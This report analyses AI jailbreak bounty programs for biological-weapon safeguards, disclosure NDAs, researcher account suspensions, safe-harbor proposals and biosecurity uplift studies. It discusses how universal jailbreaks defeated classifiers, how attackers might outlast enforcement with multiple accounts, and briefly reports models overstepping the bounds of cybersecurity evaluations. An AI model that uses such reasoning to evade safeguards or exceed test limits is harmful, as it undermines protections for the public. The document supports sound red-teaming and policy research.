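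Two features of the demonstration helped the attackers. They could see immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a person trying to make a weapon would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although with a real product it could have investigated anyone who repeatedly triggered them. However, the attackers had only a week, and a serious attacker who succeeded would not have reported it on the feedback form.

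In May 2025, Anthropic raised the maximum bounty to $25,000 for tests of an unreleased version of the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). On 22 May the company moved the participants to a new program on Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues report results from this and later testing of four versions of the defense, all tested with eight questions. They call a method a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer at least six of the eight with half the detail of an unguarded model.

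| Version of the filters | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Methods that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads the answer together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap first filter that passes suspicious chats to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| The production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

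The last version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of testing while refusing only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, so the defense had become both strong and practical. The trend is encouraging, but the counts are too small to rank the versions with confidence. If the production version had been as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but there would still have been about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between the second and third versions, so the later testers faced a different task.

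According to a footnote in the paper, bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in the third version, but expert red teamers working outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak therefore shows that these participants didn't find one at these prices, and is weak evidence about a better-equipped team. The same caution applies to Claude Fable 5, for which about 100,000 attempts in a public bounty led to two jailbreaks for specific tasks and no universal one, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*.

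### Why both companies fix the questions

In these programs, the company writes a short list of questions, and participants try to get the model to answer them. The list determines in advance which hazardous outputs the test will produce. Even a hundred successful testers would produce only versions of the same few answers, which are much easier to guard than a hundred different discoveries about pathogens.

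The company can also leave the most dangerous subjects off its list of questions. Sharma and colleagues describe the ten questions in the first bounty as "non-infohazardous", so even leaked answers should have been of little use to a weapon maker. But they also recommend choosing questions that malicious actors would need answered, because some of their questions proved much easier than others and the choice affected the result. These aims conflict, because the more closely a question matches a real obstacle in building a weapon, the more dangerous it is to have a good answer in a tester's chat history. Neither company publishes its current questions, so outsiders can't tell which aim each has favored.

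Fixed questions also make it possible to grade thousands of answers without a weapons specialist reading each one. Anthropic first puts each question to a "helpful-only" model, which has no safety training. A language model uses those answers to write a rubric, a checklist of the key facts in a full answer. A second model then scores a participant's answer against the rubric. The answer passes if it scores at least half the helpful-only model's average. This method requires fixed questions because a question nobody had foreseen would have no rubric.

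The checklist also has weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports had mostly exploited the grading rather than the filters, for instance by earning points through length. The rubric also had trouble distinguishing ordinary knowledge from instructions that someone could act on. In the public demonstration, the grading model refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions overall and 10 percent on the fourth question, although Anthropic calculates that regrading would have changed the outcome for only 0.26 percent. A grader without safeguards avoids these refusals but requires running another model that will discuss anything.

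In later rounds, Anthropic gave participants the retired questions and their rubrics for practice, and found that the quality of reports improved. Sharing rubrics is a reasonable way to explain what counts as success, but a rubric lists the facts that make a dangerous answer useful, so it may be more sensitive than the question it belongs to. Sharing them is safe only if the retired questions were as harmless as those in the first bounty, and Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether they were.

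### How much a perfect score demands

OpenAI's main prize requires success on every question, so even a method that usually works on a single question can easily fail. Suppose a method has a 90 percent chance of working on each question, independently of the others. Its chance of clearing all five questions in one run would be about 59 percent (0.9⁵). With the ten questions of 2025, it would fall to about 35 percent. Someone who could run the method three times, starting afresh each time, would have about a 93 percent chance of clearing all five questions at least once.

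Real questions differ in difficulty, so a perfect score is harder to reach than the average success rate suggests. In Anthropic's first bounty, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question at the half-detail standard, but only four answered the hardest. Suppose a method works 99 percent of the time on four questions and 30 percent of the time on the fifth. Its average success rate is 85 percent, but it answers all five in only 29 percent of runs. If it never worked on the fifth question, it could not win the main prize.

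Requiring every answer filters out lucky hits and tricks that depend on the wording of one question. It also fits the argument that a weapon maker needs help at every step. But the fifth question may concern something a particular attacker already knows or could learn from another model. Attackers can also pool their methods. No single report in the first bounty came close to ten answers, but at least four reports passed on each question, even the hardest. Somebody holding all the reports would therefore have had a passing answer to every question, though the grading was generous.

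### Serious findings without a set reward

Several discoveries that a safety team would want to hear about fall outside the main prize in one program or both:

- A tester gets a complete and correct answer to the most dangerous question on the list, but to none of the others.
- A tester answers all of OpenAI's questions with a different prompt for each. OpenAI advertised $10,000 for this in 2025 and no longer does.
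- A method answers every question but triggers moderation, which ruled it out for the main prize in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds. An attacker with a supply of disposable accounts might not care.
- A method defeats the safeguards on chemical or nuclear weapons but not on biology, the only subject of both current programs.
- A jailbreak is already circulating online. Anthropic pays for novel ones, and Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for reporting others but mentions no reward.

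Some of these might still earn a smaller sum. OpenAI reserves the right to pay for partial success, and Anthropic's sliding scale rewards more detailed answers. But these awards are at each company's sole discretion, so a tester can't plan months of unpaid work around them. OpenAI's general program for safety flaws, the *Safety Bug Bounty*, excludes jailbreaks and refers people interested in biological risks to the private campaigns.

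For the third and fourth versions of its filters, Anthropic deliberately widened the difference in price by raising the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cutting them for methods that answered fewer questions. It also increased the payout by 5 percent for each additional answer with at least three-quarters of the unguarded model's detail. These changes direct effort to the flaws that Anthropic worries about most, but they also pay testers to continue after the safeguards have plainly failed, and so to produce more dangerous text than they need to demonstrate the failure. Sharma and colleagues had seen the opposite problem in the first bounty, which paid the full reward for half the detail and gave testers little reason to look for anything stronger.

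A bounty can also miss weaknesses that lie outside the system its participants can reach. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports on one that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report in August. Its biology filters had been switched off for 11 months in conversations with contractors, so nobody needed a jailbreak to get past them. A bounty hunter could have tested a copy of the public product, with all its filters running, without noticing this gap.

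### What the NDAs keep from the public

Anthropic lists what its participants may not disclose without permission:

- any jailbreak or vulnerability, even after Anthropic has fixed it
- the test questions
- details of the classifiers and other safeguards
- information about the models under test
- the identity of other participants
- any other information related to the program.

The last item makes the others nearly redundant. OpenAI's wording for the GPT-5.5 round was shorter but just as broad. It covered "communications", so a participant couldn't even publish an email in which OpenAI rejected a report.

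Anthropic is more open to disclosure in its separate security bounty for software flaws, which excludes jailbreaks. It writes in the rules that it fully supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities publicly and asks only to coordinate the timing. A researcher can therefore expect to publish a flaw in the company's website eventually, but may have to keep a jailbreak of its biological weapons safeguards secret permanently.

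The objection to this silence is that the public depends on these defenses and can't inspect them. Customers and governments hear about a weakness only if the developer decides to tell them. For example, judging by the bounty alone, the third version of Anthropic's filters seemed free of universal jailbreaks, and readers know otherwise because the company added a footnote. A participant who thinks a developer has wrongly dismissed a report, or left a flaw open for months, has no public recourse. The terms are also unequal, because Anthropic may publish whatever participants submit but the participants may not. Academics who need to publish therefore have a good reason to stay away, and the programs lose their skills.

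The companies' best reply is that anyone with an account can use a working jailbreak as soon as it is published. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity includes "discoverability" as one of four factors. A method that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. On this scale, publishing a jailbreak makes it more severe. In the same document, Anthropic endorses the security profession's long-held view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, but it is discussing software flaws. Thousands of organizations may run a faulty program, and each has to learn of the flaw to protect itself. But only the developer can repair a model that it hosts, so seeing the exact prompt gives the public little protection.

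Even the rule on fixed jailbreaks has some basis. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.6 suggested that similar jailbreaks may survive a fix, so an old method may help an attacker find a new one. This is a reason to withhold the method itself for a long time, perhaps indefinitely if it exploits something basic about how models work.

Companies could publish the number of universal jailbreaks that participants found in a given year, the hours they spent, and the weeks each flaw stayed open, because nobody could build a weapon from these figures. Anthropic has published the first two for several rounds, and after its public demonstration it named the winners and outlined their general approaches. OpenAI could do the same for its own bounty. It already lets professional evaluators disclose more than bounty participants. SecureBio told the public about the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals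 after OpenAI had closed it, but a bounty participant with a comparable finding would need OpenAI's consent to mention it. Both companies could keep every prompt secret and still let participants state, after a fixed period, that they had reported a universal jailbreak and whether the company had accepted it.

Public claims made outside the programs are hard to check for a related reason. In June 2026, Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reported on a researcher who claimed to have broken the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic may well have been right, but readers had only its word against the researcher's. The bounty's questions and rubrics would be a natural way to test such a claim, but both are confidential. An independent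 body that held copies could run the test and announce the result without publishing either.

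## Account suspensions and the case for a safe harbor

Bounty participants at least have an agreement to point to if the developer suspends their accounts, but many people who test AI models do not. These academics, journalists, artists and hobbyists use ordinary accounts, and the developer's enforcement system treats them like any other customer who repeatedly asks for prohibited content.

### How a tester looks to the enforcement system

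OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 system card that it uses a mix of software and human reviewers to look for abuse. The software usually includes classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and suspicious. A classifier can analyze what a user types but can't verify why they typed it. Users can explain their purpose, but an attacker is also likely to claim to be a safety researcher.

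A tester's account record may well look worse than an attacker's. An attacker can stop after getting a useful answer, but a tester then has to repeat the request to learn how often it works, reword it to learn why, and try the same technique on other subjects. If a classifier flags one in ten prompts from each, an attacker who succeeds after 20 prompts gets about two flags and a tester who continues to 500 gets about 50. A developer that bans users based on their number of flags would therefore ban the tester first.

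In describing its vetted access for cybersecurity work, OpenAI warns that its monitors for suspicious activity may affect innocent developers and security professionals while it adjusts its policies and classifiers.

### Documented suspensions

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is the main source on suspended researchers. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, the chatbot company Inflection and the image generator company Midjourney suspended accounts during public interest research, with the most suspensions at Midjourney. It omits the details of most cases to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders can't check what they were doing or whether the developers had other reasons to suspend them.

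The exception is the artist Reid Southen, who published evidence with Gary Marcus that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Longpre and colleagues add that suspensions without refunds quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it difficult to open a new account. Southen co-wrote their paper, so this account is first-hand but one-sided. Midjourney later warned in its terms of service that if users knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You".

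The best-documented recent case involves a security researcher known as log4j, who was using an AI model rather than testing one. In October 2026, log4j used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to study the software in a Samsung television, and OpenAI banned log4j for "cyber abuse". *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that many people were using AI in this way to take control of devices they owned. Other Codex users reported warnings or restrictions, and users of Anthropic's Claude Code ran into refusals.

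*禁令解封！* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), gives the dates. OpenAI closed the account on 23 October, two days after log4j published the work on the television, and about $500 in credit was lost. Three days later, an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, wrote that such blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries" and that OpenAI didn't prohibit reverse engineering with Codex. On 3 November, OpenAI restored the account and apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" it.

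OpenAI banned a customer for something it allows, and took 11 days to correct the mistake during a public row. The case is evidence of how accurately OpenAI enforces its rules, but provides little evidence of its attitude to safety research. A person testing the model's safeguards would be in a weaker position than log4j, because they would actually have broken the usage policy and there might be no mistake for OpenAI to correct.

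### What seven developers promised in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues also compared the published policies of seven developers. They checked whether each company has any safe harbor, describes how it enforces its usage policy, gives users some reason when it blocks their prompts, and offers a way to appeal.

| Developer | Safe harbor | Describes enforcement | Gives some reason | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
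| OpenAI | Security research and "academic model safety research" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Permission for adversarial testing, without an explicit legal promise | No | No | No |

Even Google and Inflection gave only general reasons, and no developer told users specifically what was wrong with a given prompt. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so their promises are of limited use to anyone who expects to embarrass them.

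OpenAI's entry in the survey looks better partly because the company saw an early draft and widened its safe harbor in late January 2024. The authors still found the new wording ambiguous. They had emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy and got no reply.

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, allowed testers to attack its models. They had to immediately report any output that broke its rules, and they could use that output only to document the attack responsibly. These conditions are closer to the written terms of a contracted test than a bare promise not to sue would be.

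The survey covered GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and several of the companies have since changed their programs. A later brief by some of the same people, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), repeats that no major developer offers comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. But it cites the same review of seven companies, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Whether fear of suspension deters testing

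Much of the argument for a safe harbor depends on its supporters' confident claim that researchers avoid useful tests because they fear losing their accounts. In the policy proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) accuse companies of "implicitly threatening to ban" people who demonstrate flaws. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre adds that researchers may worry about their chances of getting a job at these companies. Both statements are plausible, but they come from the same small group, and neither shows how many projects researchers have abandoned.

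The closest thing to evidence is a list of themes that Longpre and colleagues drew from informal discussions with others in the field for their 2024 paper. By their account, many researchers wait until someone else has tried a type of test, then stay within the same limits. Some may choose milder attacks over dangerous ones, or text over images. Others share their findings only with close contacts because they don't know what they are allowed to publish.

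The paper describes this sample as skewed, since everyone in it had chosen to do safety research. It leaves out anyone who was scared off completely, so it could understate the problem. But the people in these discussions had an interest in better access and might have overstated the problem.

Researchers' behavior is hard to interpret. Longpre and colleagues believe that most of this work was on models from Meta and OpenAI. Meta's Llama models fit the theory well, because researchers can download and test them without an account that could be closed. OpenAI could close accounts, yet researchers tested its models anyway, perhaps because its enforcement was often lax. The paper also cites dozens of published attacks on AI models, so the threat of suspension hasn't stopped such research.

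The risk of suspension may have changed which subjects people choose. If a biologist tests a chatbot for bias and avoids asking about pathogens, the number of published papers won't reflect that choice. Koebler reports something similar among people who took apart their televisions, some of whom said they were moving to AI models that no company could lock them out of. This evidence is anecdotal, and those people were trying to get a job done rather than to test anything.

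The evidence from social media is firmer. More than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them, according to a report that Longpre and colleagues cite. But that evidence concerns lawsuits rather than account suspensions, and a company that researchers had particular reasons to fear. A study of AI testing would have to find people who gave up on a project and ask them why. It could also compare research on OpenAI's models before and after January 2024, when the company widened its safe harbor.

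The case for a safe harbor rests only partly on deterrence. Even when the threat of suspension doesn't deter a researcher, an actual suspension stops their work, and often other work that relied on the same account.

### The two proposed safe harbors

In March 2024, the authors launched an open letter through the Knight First Amendment Institute to ask AI companies for a legal and a technical safe harbor. Over 350 researchers and advocates signed it.

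The legal half of the safe harbor responds to two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around a technical lock on copyrighted work. It isn't settled how either law applies to a jailbreak, but when The New York Times sued OpenAI, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model had amounted to hacking.

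Under the proposal, a developer would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. The developer would also treat their work as authorized, waive any terms of service that forbid it, and make their good faith known if somebody else sued them. The most important condition, according to the authors, is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith.

A company's promise can't bind a prosecutor, so Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments protect responsible tests that produce illegal material. This protection could be set out in statute, as with the UK's legal defense for testing that involves child sexual abuse material.

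The technical half would protect researchers' accounts. The developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize good-faith research, and would not restrict a project just because the results might hurt the company. It would also run an access program with independent review of proposals, provide a transparent process for appealing suspensions, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalized.

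Researchers would take on duties in return:

- They test only the systems in scope.
- They report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as releasing them would be illegal.
- They avoid disrupting the service, destroying data, violating privacy or making the product worse for other users.
- If they come across other people's data, they stop testing, report it at once and delete every copy.

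These duties come from computer security, so they include a clear rule for accidentally finding a stranger's medical file but none for receiving a working protocol for a toxin. The authors say that their list is incomplete and that disclosure policies often have extra conditions for the most dangerous exploits. Still, a 90-day limit that suits a software flaw is much too short for a hazardous output.

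Someone also has to decide who counts as a researcher. One option is for universities, nonprofits or a public body such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource to authorize researchers in advance, give them API keys (access codes) and take responsibility for any misuse of those keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.

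The other option is to review suspensions afterwards. The paper sketches a system in which researchers register their names, API key, affiliation, timeline and forbidden subjects before they start. When a classifier flags an account, the company looks for a matching registration. It then checks whether the account belongs to a recognized institution, whether the violations fit the stated plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure policy. If the company still suspends the account, the researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and with a decision in a fair period, such as 30 days.

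This would work well for a university laboratory but would help Southen much less. Southen's suspensions are the paper's main example of the problem, yet as an independent artist, Southen would presumably fail the first check.

### What has changed since 2024

The argument for a legal safe harbor failed its first test in October 2024. The US Copyright Office, which considers exemptions from section 1201 every three years, declined to recommend one that a petition had sought for research into bias in generative AI. Its main reason was that most of the obstacles researchers described came from the companies' control of their own platforms, and an exemption would not remove them. That reasoning in a way supports a technical safe harbor, because no change to copyright law would have reopened Southen's account.

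In 2025, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues followed up with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed standard forms for reporting flaws in AI systems, standard rules of engagement for outside researchers, and disclosure programs with legal safe harbors at every major provider. It also proposed a system for sharing reports with other companies whose systems might have the same flaw. A jailbreak often works on several developers' models, so a researcher may need permission from all of them.

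The bounty company HackerOne (2026) began offering part of this in January 2026. Organizations that adopt its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party sues. The safe harbor covers only AI systems that the organization owns or controls. As CyberScoop notes, the US Justice Department had announced four years earlier that it would no longer seek charges over good-faith security research. HackerOne is trying to extend similar protection to people who study unintended behavior in AI.

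HackerOne addresses the "sole discretion" problem by advising that an organization shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and shouldn't withdraw protection afterwards. But program owners have to switch on the AI safe harbor, while new programs automatically get the older one for conventional security research. Adopting the AI version doesn't widen a program's scope, so a company could display the badge and still exclude its main chatbot. HackerOne also makes no explicit promise about automated suspensions, although the exemptions from terms of service might help a researcher argue for reinstatement.

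The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. It covers outside evaluators who get free access to a model after its release. Developers who sign the code promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. They also normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

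Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety, use their findings as a threat, or ignore the developer's disclosure procedure. The ban on technical retaliation is close to what the open letter asked for. However, developers choose the evaluators using criteria they publish, so somebody who simply opens an account and starts testing isn't covered.

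Developers have put more effort into vetting users than into protecting people they have not vetted. Through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, individuals can verify their identity and companies can request access for a whole team, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. A separate, invitation-only program offers more permissive models. In November 2026 the company added GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed for finding and fixing software flaws. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI trained it to be more cautious about what users intend.

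These programs help people who use a model to attack software, which is a different activity from attacking the model. Members must still obey OpenAI's usage policies, so verification alone doesn't entitle anyone to look for jailbreaks. It may reduce mistaken bans like log4j's, but only for people willing to identify themselves to the company.

### How developers shield contracted testers

A developer has several ways to keep its enforcement system from acting against a tester it has hired. It can give the tester a dedicated account, register their email address, provide a separate endpoint (the address to which a program sends its prompts), tag their traffic, or warn the enforcement team in advance. Public documents confirm only some of these methods.

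Anthropic's bounty terms document the dedicated accounts and registered addresses, and OpenAI's system cards document the special endpoints. OpenAI (2026) confirms that some cybersecurity evaluations use custom configurations with lowered safeguards to measure what the model can do.

NIST's 2008 guide to security testing describes close equivalents of tagged traffic and advance notice. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a procedure for its abuse team, though both may well have one. An email alias is of little use unless someone has configured the enforcement system to recognize it.

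A tester with a special endpoint could still be banned, because a developer could switch off a model's filters for the tester and leave account enforcement running. It could also switch off enforcement and leave the filters on. A contract should therefore list the classifiers, the human review and the penalties separately, and state which apply to the tester.

### Why a full test needs both kinds of account

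Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer's classifier flags one attempt in ten at random and an account is banned at its third flag. An account without an exemption then lasts 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 attempts on average. About 7 percent of these accounts would be banned within ten attempts, and only about one in 500 would survive 100.

Suppose the model has a weakness that shows up in one attempt out of 200, whether or not the classifier flags that attempt. A tester with an exempt account who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

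The tester with an ordinary account has to find the weakness before the third flag. Each attempt has a 0.005 chance of success and a 0.0995 chance of a flag without success, so the chance that such a flag comes before a success is 0.0995 ÷ 0.1045, or about 95 percent. The tester fails if this happens three times in a row, which has a probability of about 86 percent, and so finds the weakness only about 14 percent of the time.

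The developer would probably miss the weakness if it tested only with ordinary accounts. But it needs some ordinary accounts to measure the effect of the ban, which cuts a lone attacker's chance of success from near certainty to about one in seven.

That protection depends on how well the developer can keep banned people out. An attacker who can open ten accounts, one after another, has about a 77 percent chance of success. Blocking credit cards and email addresses, as Longpre and colleagues describe, makes each new account harder to get, but a test with a single exempt account can't show how much harder.

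The example also assumes that flags and successes are unrelated, which is unlikely. A successful attack might produce text so obviously dangerous that the classifier nearly always flags it. The attacker may then get one answer but will struggle to get the dozens that a weapons project needs. Or the method that works on the model might also work on the classifier, and the attacker could continue for months. Testing on an exempt account can show which case applies if the developer leaves the classifier running but doesn't act on its flags, because the log will then record when the account would have been banned.

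Human reviewers are harder to test because they will treat an account differently if they know it belongs to a tester. To test them, the tester needs to repeat the successful method from new, ordinary accounts, and a few senior people should know about the test but not the reviewers. The contract should promise to reinstate these accounts if reviewers suspend them, and to leave the tester's other accounts alone. Otherwise the tester risks losing access for doing what the developer asked.

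### Abuse and theft of exempt accounts

The strongest reason for developers to refuse exemptions is that criminals would want them too. Someone planning an attack could pose as a researcher, a real researcher could turn out to be malicious, or a thief could steal a researcher's login. OpenAI evidently takes theft seriously, since it told individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber to protect their accounts with a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, by 1 September 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, reports that members who did not would return to ordinary access.

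Supporters of a safe harbor reply that the developer would judge a researcher's conduct afterwards, and that anyone who broke the law or the disclosure policy would get no protection. Longpre and colleagues borrow this argument from an earlier proposal for research on social media, and they conclude that a safe harbor would not enable additional misuse.

Judging good faith afterwards seems right for the legal safe harbor, because a malicious user who claims to be a researcher can still end up in court. The argument is much weaker for an exempt account, because a later finding of bad faith can't take back a weapons protocol the account has already produced. Deciding afterwards is fine for research on bias or copyright, where one bad answer does little damage, but in biology the developer has good reason to vet researchers before exempting them. The authors concede that distinguishing researchers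 from attackers is the main difficulty and call for more evidence on the trade-off.

Honest testers can also lose control of a test. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its outside testing partners had reported incidents in which a model went beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI attributed the incidents to the testing configurations and controls, combined with the growing abilities of recent models. Better vetting of the testers would not have prevented the incidents, because nobody had stolen an account or lied about a purpose.

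Developers can reduce these risks by limiting each exemption to one subject, setting an expiry date, requiring a hardware key and having someone outside the tester's organization read the logs. The risk also depends heavily on what the exemption removes. Someone who steals an account with lowered safeguards can ask for dangerous material directly. If the developer has exempted the account only from bans and left every refusal and filter in place, the thief gets more attempts but still has to find a jailbreak.

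## Biological test results: substitute tasks, storage and disclosure

A biologist with an exempt account can get a dangerous answer from a model without being banned. People then have to store the answer, grade it, perhaps show it to a second specialist, and describe it in a public report without revealing it. Each step adds readers or copies. The surest way to prevent a leak is to design the test so that the model never writes a dangerous answer.

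### A laboratory trial with harmless materials

A substitute task is a harmless task that researchers test in place of a dangerous one because it needs the same skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that used five substitute tasks with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Together the tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial was an uplift study, which measures how much better people do with an AI model than with ordinary resources.

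Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocol or teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

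The researchers controlled the hazard by choosing cells, bacteria and a virus that don't cause disease, and by keeping the tasks biologically unconnected so that the five results didn't add up to anything dangerous. This made the rest of the study much simpler to run. They could advertise at universities and on social media, and their published entry conditions include no background check. They kept participants' laboratory notebooks on Google Drive and published the goals and pass marks for every task. Even so, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of publication before authorizing it. Two funders each had a seat on that board, one of them the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by the AI industry.

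The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 percent), and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was significant, although the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without (P = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The researchers later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

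This result does not prove that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80 percent chance would have required about 630 participants, by the usual approximation. The participants may also have got less help from the models than a determined person would. In the AI group, 40 percent never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and the models they tested are now well over a year old.

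### OpenAI's 2024 study with dangerous questions

OpenAI had earlier asked people to research genuinely dangerous subjects. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study in which 100 people answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. In each group, half the people had only the internet and half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students with GPT-4 used the standard version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards.

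OpenAI limited the study to biologists who were US citizens or permanent residents and had passed a criminal background check. They signed an NDA and took training in confidentiality and in dual-use research, which can serve both good and harmful ends. The trainers told them not to discuss the study, post about it or save anything the model wrote. They worked at a secure site, where staff took away their phones and a proctor watched their screens. The servers sat behind a firewall in a restricted part of OpenAI's network, and access to the models ended with the experiment.

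Each of the five tasks involved a different biological agent and process, so a participant who answered them all would still not have a plan for any single weapon. OpenAI also kept the group of participants small, reasoning that every repeat of the study would expose new people to the information and that other developers would be running similar studies.

Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by an average of 0.88 points out of 10, and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are only of historical interest, but the description of the precautions is still useful because developers seldom publish this much about how they keep a test secure.

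The precautions had drawbacks. OpenAI switched off GPT-4's browsing and data analysis tools for security reasons, which may have made the model less helpful. It also limited each participant to one supervised five-hour session, although this probably mattered less, since only two people failed to finish. Because the sample was small, the study could detect only very large effects. Recruiting another 500 people would have been expensive, as it would have been for Hong and colleagues, and would also have meant having 500 more people spend an afternoon researching biological weapons.

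OpenAI withheld the list of tasks and the grading rubrics, and covered parts of a sample model answer with gray bars. It published the average scores, the statistical tests, and one sample question with a few of its grading criteria. It saved the participants' queries to the model for later analysis and gave no date for deleting them. At least two outside specialists graded the answers, and a model then checked the grades.

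### What a substitute task leaves untested

Substitute tasks don't test whether a model's safeguards would stop the dangerous version, because a harmless request gives the model no reason to refuse. Hong and colleagues measured how much help the models could give with their classifiers off. A developer would need a separate test, with real or realistic dangerous requests, to learn how much of that help an attacker could get.

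The model's knowledge may also differ between the two tasks. Textbooks and videos cover common laboratory techniques thoroughly, but public writing about a particular pathogen may be sparse or wrong, and a developer may have removed some of it from the training data. A model could therefore be much more helpful with the substitute than with the dangerous task. If the substitute includes an obstacle that the dangerous task doesn't have, the test could instead underestimate how much the model would help with the dangerous task.

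Some of the gaps come directly from the safety measures. Hong and colleagues kept their tasks unconnected so that the results would be harmless, but as a result nobody had to carry a flawed product from one stage into the next. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. OpenAI's study, by contrast, asked about real threats, but participants only wrote down their answers, so the study didn't establish whether they could have carried them out.

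Automated tests have similar problems. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* criticizes a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) in which the model has to find errors that the designers planted in published laboratory protocols. It is unclear how closely the planted errors resemble those people make in practice, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol. On this view, a high score might reflect a skill that an attacker has little use for.

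A developer could check a substitute by testing the same models on a large set of harmless questions and a small, closely guarded set of dangerous ones. If the models that do best on the first set also do best on the second, the developer can use the harmless questions for most later tests. NIST's pilot with television plots included no such comparison. The developer would have to repeat the check as its models and training data changed. Somebody would still have to produce and grade a few dangerous answers, but a few dozen answers held by four people are far easier to protect than the output of a hundred participants.

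### Who keeps the transcript

Government testers also elicit dangerous answers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said it had got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. Transcripts of such tests need a designated owner, a set storage location and a date when retention ends.

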